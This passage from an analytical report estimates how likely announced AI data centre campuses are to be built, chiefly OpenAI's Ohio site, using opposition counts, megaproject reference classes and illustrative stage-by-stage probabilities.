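Three groups count data center projects affected by opposition, but they use different measures. Heatmap, a news and research company, counts projects cancelled because of local opposition. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) gives Heatmap's annual totals, and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives the cancelled projects' combined power demand. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) explains that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, also counts projects that opposition has stopped. Data Center Watch, run by the research firm 10a Labs, includes delayed projects too, so its totals are much higher.

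| Source of the count | What it includes | Period | Projects | Stated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Cancelled | 2024 | 6 | Not given |
| Heatmap | Cancelled | 2025 | At least 25 | At least 4.7 GW |
| Relae | Stopped | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 | Not given |
| Relae | Stopped | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
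| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's latest count, formally rejecting seven and banning four through zoning, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Gutierrez (2026) identified cancelled projects, compared the communities' demographics and sorted opponents' arguments by theme for an earlier Relae report, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*. Such lists still depend on judgement, because a developer who blames the neighbours may also have lost a tenant or a loan.

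Cancellations are clearly rising, but so is the number of proposals, and most counts don't show what share of projects fail. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* calls the first quarter's total the largest on record. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the total fell in the second quarter but still equalled more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in that period. That share is probably too high for data centres in general, since a group that studies opposition is more likely to notice the projects people oppose. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed findings, which gives it some reason to count generously.

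The projects that fail are much smaller than the giant campuses. The 25 cancellations Heatmap counted in 2025 averaged about 190 megawatts, less than a quarter of Abilene's capacity. Big developers can offer more money, fight longer in court and choose communities that want them. Some of the cancelled capacity will move to another county, so the national loss is smaller than the cancelled total.

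Counts of delays from all causes are even less certain. Sightline Climate warned in February that up to half of the data centres due worldwide in 2026 could be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition, Axios reported. SemiAnalysis disputes a widely repeated version of this claim about American sites. It agrees that some projects are being delayed or cancelled, but says it correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would reach 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026 because many of CoreWeave's sites were on time. Sightline's figure is best treated as an upper limit, since some of the projects with no visible construction may never have been serious.

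### Attempts to stop the whole build-out

Legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoriums on data centre construction in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban new data centres, according to Data Center Watch. On 3 November, local voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, approving 27 restrictions and rejecting 13 proposals that would have helped developers, Giella reported. The issue was already contentious enough in these places to reach the ballot, so the results don't represent the whole country.

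Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a ban on new data centres, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. Several leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium after the November elections. Trump would almost certainly veto one, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, so a national ban is unlikely before January 2029. A state moratorium is a more immediate risk, especially for campuses that still need permits.

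Two other efforts target AI development rather than construction. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

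The lawsuit was only three weeks old in early December, and it depends on an ambitious use of a consumer-protection law. If either effort succeeded, companies could still finish their campuses and run existing models on them. But they would have less reason to build more, and lenders might stop financing the later phases well before a judge or Congress made a final decision.

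## How likely is an announced project to be built?

On illustrative assumptions, the Ohio campus has about a 40% chance of running its first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the plan, by the end of 2028, and about a 5% chance of running all eight gigawatts by the end of 2032. Either figure could be described as the chance that the campus will be "built".

### Writing a question that can be settled

The claim that OpenAI's Ohio campus will be built has no date and no size, so nobody could show it to be wrong. A testable question needs a date, a threshold and a source that settles the answer. One such question is whether the campus will have at least 800 megawatts of IT power running on 31 December 2028, according to Epoch AI's database as it stands on 31 March 2029.

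The question has to specify IT power, because 800 megawatts of facility power would provide only about 570 to 670 megawatts of IT power. The three-month gap gives Epoch AI time to correct its figures, as it has had to do for Abilene.

"Running" is harder to define. Epoch AI notes in its study of construction times that some companies call a site operational when it draws power, and others when its computers are online. Developers also promise "delivery", which can mean handing an empty building to the tenant. By default, Epoch AI counts a building as operating 150 days after crews finish the roof, or later if the cooling or power equipment is missing. By that rule, the Ohio buildings would need roofs by early August 2028.

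The threshold makes the biggest difference. The table assumes that all seventeen buildings are the same size.

| What "built" could mean | IT power | Share of OpenAI's lease |
|---|---|---|
| One building | 472 MW | 6% |
| OpenAI's first phase | 800 MW | 10% |
| Six buildings | 2,832 MW | 35% |
| The part Nvidia has guaranteed | 4,250 MW | 53% |
| All seventeen buildings | 8,024 MW | 100% |

*Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) examines the applications to Ohio's environmental agency in which the six-building plan appears. Those applications may cover only the first batch of permits, but if SB Energy stopped there, it could still say it had built a giant campus.

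Two other sources could provide firmer evidence than satellite images, though later. Under the draft terms, SB Energy's yearly payments to Pike County would depend on the number of operating buildings, so the county's accounts would show how many were operating. OpenAI has also promised a yearly report that covers the project's energy use.

A badly chosen threshold can make a forecast almost useless for judging whether a project will be built. One question on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, was whether OpenAI/Microsoft would confirm plans in 2024 to build a supercomputer like the rumoured $100 billion Stargate. Confirmation of any AI data centre costing more than $20 billion would have counted as a yes, even if nobody had started work on it. The question therefore measured whether companies would announce a project, which they do readily.

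### How similar projects turned out

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past projects, and then adjust for how the new one differs. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has collected data on thousands of large projects. He found that only 8.5% met their original cost and time estimates, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023). In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he wrote that nine in ten very large projects go over budget and that private projects do too.

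These figures measure how often projects were late or over budget, not how often their owners abandoned them. They are a good reason to doubt the Ohio campus's dates and costs, but a weaker reason to think it will not be built.

Overruns also depend heavily on the kind of project. Nuclear plants cost 120% more than planned on average and take 65% longer, according to a passage from Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Solar farms run only about 1% over budget. Flyvbjerg argues that solar builders improve with practice because a solar farm consists of small identical parts, while a nuclear plant is usually a one-off. He told Jakobsen and Mortensen (2026), in *For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter*, that companies should build data centres this way too, repeating the same or closely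 related projects hundreds of times.

Seventeen similar buildings in Ohio would suit that approach, though the first would still be much larger than any AI building now open. The book gives average cost overruns of 62% for buildings, 16% for fossil-fuel power plants and 8% for transmission lines. A 62% overrun on SB Energy's share of the campus would add about $97 billion. Repetition should keep the actual overrun lower, but some projects go far over the average. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of IT projects in Flyvbjerg's data went more than 50% over budget, by an average of 447%.

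Recent American chip factories show how differently similar projects can turn out:

| Fab | First production date promised | Later or actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, Fab 1 | 2024 | Late 2024 | None |
| TSMC Arizona, Fab 2 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | About a year |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Late 2024 | 2026 | About two years |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | Five to six years |

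In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first fab to 2025, then recovered most of the lost time. Intel's much longer delay came mainly from a shortage of money and customers. SB Energy's later phases in Ohio face the same risk, because the company has to raise money for each building and OpenAI has to keep growing.

Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin is the best-known American project that shrank. In 2017 the company promised to invest $10 billion and employ 13,000 people making large display screens, in return for up to $4 billion in state incentives. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the state cut the incentives to $80 million in 2021, after it became clear that the original factory wouldn't be built. The state's development agency, WEDC (2025), verified that Foxconn had invested nearly $717 million and created 1,242 jobs by the end of 2024, about 7% of the investment and 10% of the jobs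 it had promised.

Foxconn has since agreed to expand, which would bring it to 12% of the investment and 20% of the jobs it originally promised by the end of 2029. Microsoft is building its Fairwater campus on much of the land Foxconn bought. At Epoch AI's standard price, the part already running cost about $14 billion, more than Foxconn promised for the whole factory. A site can do well even if the original project fails, so a good question about whether a project will be built has to specify whether another company's building counts.

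### How long data centres take

Data centres are the closest reference class, but the figures depend heavily on which projects an analyst includes. Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 large data centres announced since 2024, totalling 190 gigawatts of capacity. It found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was late.

SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline's list has too many speculative projects from inexperienced developers. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write that their forecasts for the end of 2026 had changed by less than 5% in six months. SemiAnalysis's objection is a good one to using Sightline's figures for the whole industry, but it is weaker for the Ohio project because the developer there is new to data centres.

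New developers also tend to underestimate how long construction takes. DataOne, which was building a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, planned to deliver its first 50 megawatts in four months. It took 10 or 11, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.

Giant campuses take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The first phase in Ohio would need about one gigawatt of facility power. If construction started in October 2026 and took the two to two and a half years that Epoch AI gives as the median, the phase would open between October 2028 and April 2029, so it has a roughly even chance of opening by the end of 2028.

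A 50% chance is probably a little too high, because the median excludes campuses that never got well into construction. SB Energy also still has to borrow the money.

### SoftBank's pledges

Son has made large American pledges before. After Trump's first election win in 2016, he promised to invest $50 billion and create 50,000 jobs. In December 2024 he promised $100 billion and 100,000 jobs over four years, according to the Associated Press's *'GET READY TO ROCK'* (2024). The $500 billion Stargate programme, which SoftBank shares with its partners, followed a month later, and the $500 billion Ohio campus followed in March 2026.

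The 2016 pledge is hard to check. Son planned to use the Vision Fund, which he had announced two months earlier and which was to hold about $100 billion, much of it from Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi. The fund invested tens of billions of dollars in American companies, so SoftBank may well have met its investment target. The jobs are harder to trace, and some of the companies did badly, including WeWork, an office-sharing company that went bankrupt in 2023.

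In 2025, the first year of its $100 billion pledge, SoftBank committed or spent at least $32 billion, almost a third of the total. More than 90% of that was a $30 billion commitment for a stake in OpenAI. SoftBank also put $2 billion into Intel and paid $375 million for the Lordstown plant. If OpenAI uses some of SoftBank's money to rent buildings from SB Energy, SoftBank could count the same dollars towards both its investment in OpenAI and its data-centre plans.

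SoftBank's record is therefore good evidence that it will spend a lot of money, but much weaker evidence that it will finish a particular campus. SB Energy has experience of building on a large scale, with about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and batteries operating in June 2026, according to Latitude Media. Its data-centre promises are less reliable. The company still forecasts "multi-gigawatts of data centers by 2027" on its website, but it has less than one gigawatt under contract outside Ohio, and nothing in Ohio is due before 2028.

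### Multiplying the stages

A project has to pass every stage to open, so a forecaster can estimate the chance of each stage, assuming that the project has passed the earlier ones, and multiply:

chance of opening = chance of stage 1 × chance of stage 2 given stage 1 × chance of stage 3 given stages 1 and 2, and so on

The percentages in the next two tables are illustrative. They fit the evidence, but nobody has measured them, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others. Here is the calculation for the first 800 megawatts by the end of 2028:

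| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders finance the first two buildings by mid-2027 | 85% | 85% |
| Permits arrive and crews lay foundations in time | 90% | 77% |
| The grid can supply the first phase | 85% | 65% |
| Both buildings are running, with chips installed, by the end of 2028 | 65% | 42% |

Financing gets a high probability because Nvidia's guarantee would protect lenders once the leases began. The last stage gets the lowest because an inexperienced developer would be constructing unusually large buildings. The resulting estimate, 42%, is slightly below the 50% estimate based on past construction times.

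An extra year would improve the odds a lot. With chances of 90%, 95%, 95% and 90%, the first phase would have a 73% chance of running by the end of 2029. Most of the risk to the first phase is therefore delay rather than failure to open at all.

The full campus depends on several things the first phase doesn't need:

| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
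| The first phase is running by the end of 2029 | 73% | 73% |
| Investors finance all the gas plants in time | 50% | 37% |
| Nvidia or another company guarantees the second half | 60% | 22% |
| Lenders finance all seventeen buildings and somebody buys the chips | 70% | 15% |
| The plants, power lines and buildings all open by the end of 2032 | 35% | 5% |

Small changes compound over five stages. Raising the chance of success at every stage by ten percentage points gives the full campus a 13% chance of opening on time, and lowering it by ten points gives a 2% chance.

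This method can also make almost anything look very unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or 2% overall, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later ones should be higher than 50%. In Ohio, financing for the gas plants would make Nvidia more willing to guarantee the second half, and the 60% in the table has to reflect that. The method also ignores ways around a stage, such as OpenAI finding another source of power.

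A campus with only a 5% chance of being built in full could still be very large. Suppose that by the end of 2032 there is an 80% chance of at least 0.8 gigawatts, 55% of at least 2.2, 30% of at least 4.25 and 5% of the full eight. The average outcome would then be between 2.2 and 4.2 gigawatts. A forecast of chip or electricity demand that included all eight gigawatts would overstate the campus's expected share by roughly two to four times.

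### Why projects fail together

The same multiplication does not work across several campuses because they share too many risks. A fall in demand for AI, a crisis over Taiwan or a credit squeeze would hit many projects in the same year.

As a small example, in October 2026 CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in a week and some of its bonds traded at distressed prices, while SB Energy and the Australian developer Firmus delayed or shelved their share sales, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). These companies have different sites and customers, but they all need investors to stay enthusiastic about AI.

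Suppose each of the five Stargate sites now under construction has a 70% chance of opening in full by the end of 2028. If the outcomes were independent, there would be a 17% chance that all five opened and about one chance in 400 that none did.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a slump that would cut each site's chance of opening to 20%, and that each site otherwise has an 82.5% chance. Each site's overall chance is still 70%, and an average of 3.5 sites still open. But the chance that all five open rises to 31%, and the chance that none does rises to about one in 15. A lender with money in all five should care much more about these last two figures than about the average.

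Some failures help other projects, as Microsoft found at Abilene. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that a cancelled equipment order frees a place for the next buyer in the queue. This softens the effect of one developer's failure but helps much less in a slump, when few buyers want the places.

### Forecasts and early doubts

FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) forecasts that OpenAI will have about 2.2 gigawatts in operation by the end of 2027. That would be all of Abilene, parts of the two other Texas sites and some capacity abroad. The forecast is plausible for Stargate alone, but FutureSearch does not make clear whether it counts sites run by Microsoft. OpenAI may use all of Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses, in which case it has already passed 2.2 gigawatts of facility power. FutureSearch also appears to date the announcement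 of five American sites to May 2026, although OpenAI announced them in September 2025. This error would make the forecast too pessimistic.

Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier data centre be* (2025) asks about the most powerful American site planned by the end of 2030, according to Epoch AI's data on that date. Good Judgment Open started each of the six possible answers at 16.67%, which is an even split rather than a forecast.

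When the question opened in December 2025, the largest planned site was Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 3,328 megawatts, but Epoch AI has since lowered its projection for the site. The lowest answer, less than 3,000 megawatts, therefore looks likely to be correct unless Epoch AI includes a larger project, such as the one in Ohio. The question is well written, but it depends on what Epoch AI expects companies to build, so its result won't measure how much they have finished.

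Within a day of Stargate's launch in January 2025, Elon Musk wrote that its backers didn't have the money. In December 2025, Whelan and colleagues reported that SoftBank's part in the programme had not yet started. This was partly right. Crews had begun clearing land in Milam County that September. Regulatory filings had indicated that the first building would be delivered by October 2026, but no computers were running there a year after the report.

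Doubts about the whole programme have proved less accurate, since Abilene is open and work has begun at every other American site. But Abilene is a poor test of whether Stargate's announcements come true, because construction there began in the second quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI, more than six months before OpenAI announced the programme. The six later sites are a better test, and none was running in early December 2026. Most had been under construction for little more than a year, so this isn't a failure yet. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that OpenAI and its partners halted sites in Britain and Norway.

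Doubts about Son's Arizona city have held up better than doubts about Stargate. In June 2025 The Information suggested that the project could be a mirage, and it still has no site or partner. At the time, Stargate had a campus under construction, while the Arizona plan hadn't been publicly announced.

The Stargate campus in New Mexico is the next good test of these forecasts. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect no power there until 2029, because the site's gas pipeline needs a full federal review. Oracle warned its partners in September that power might be late but kept its delivery date, 정 reported. If computers are running at the site by 30 June 2027, SemiAnalysis will have been much too pessimistic about a project it studied closely.

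### Which signs should change an estimate

When a project passes a stage, a forecaster can replace that stage's chance with 100%. The least certain stages therefore raise the estimate most. With the illustrative numbers above, the main signs in Ohio would have these effects:

| Sign | First 800 MW by the end of 2028 | All 8 GW by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders finance the first two buildings | 42% rises to 50% | Small rise |
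| Investors finance all the gas plants | Little change | 5% rises to 11% |
| Nvidia or another company guarantees the second half | Little change | 5% rises to 9% |
| No foundations by October 2027 | Falls below 10% | Falls below 3% |

Foundations have such a large effect because the two very large buildings would need roofs by August 2028, leaving less than a year to put up their walls and roofs.

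For projects with less public information, Knuhtsen and colleagues suggest checking for land, a definite source of power and approved permits. They think a project starts to leave the riskiest stage when it has at least two of these, and preferably all three. The first phase in Ohio has land and most of its power, while the later phases have land but are without the power plants or the full set of permits.

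Equipment orders are also strong evidence that a project will be built. Buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, so a company that cancels after ordering loses more money than one that has only issued a press release.

Larger headline sums and praise from politicians should barely change an estimate of whether a project will be built. Whether the developer meets small deadlines is more useful evidence. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that SB Energy told Ohio's environmental agency it planned to start construction in October 2026. Satellite images from the following weeks show cleared land near the first two buildings, so the company seems to have met that date or come close.
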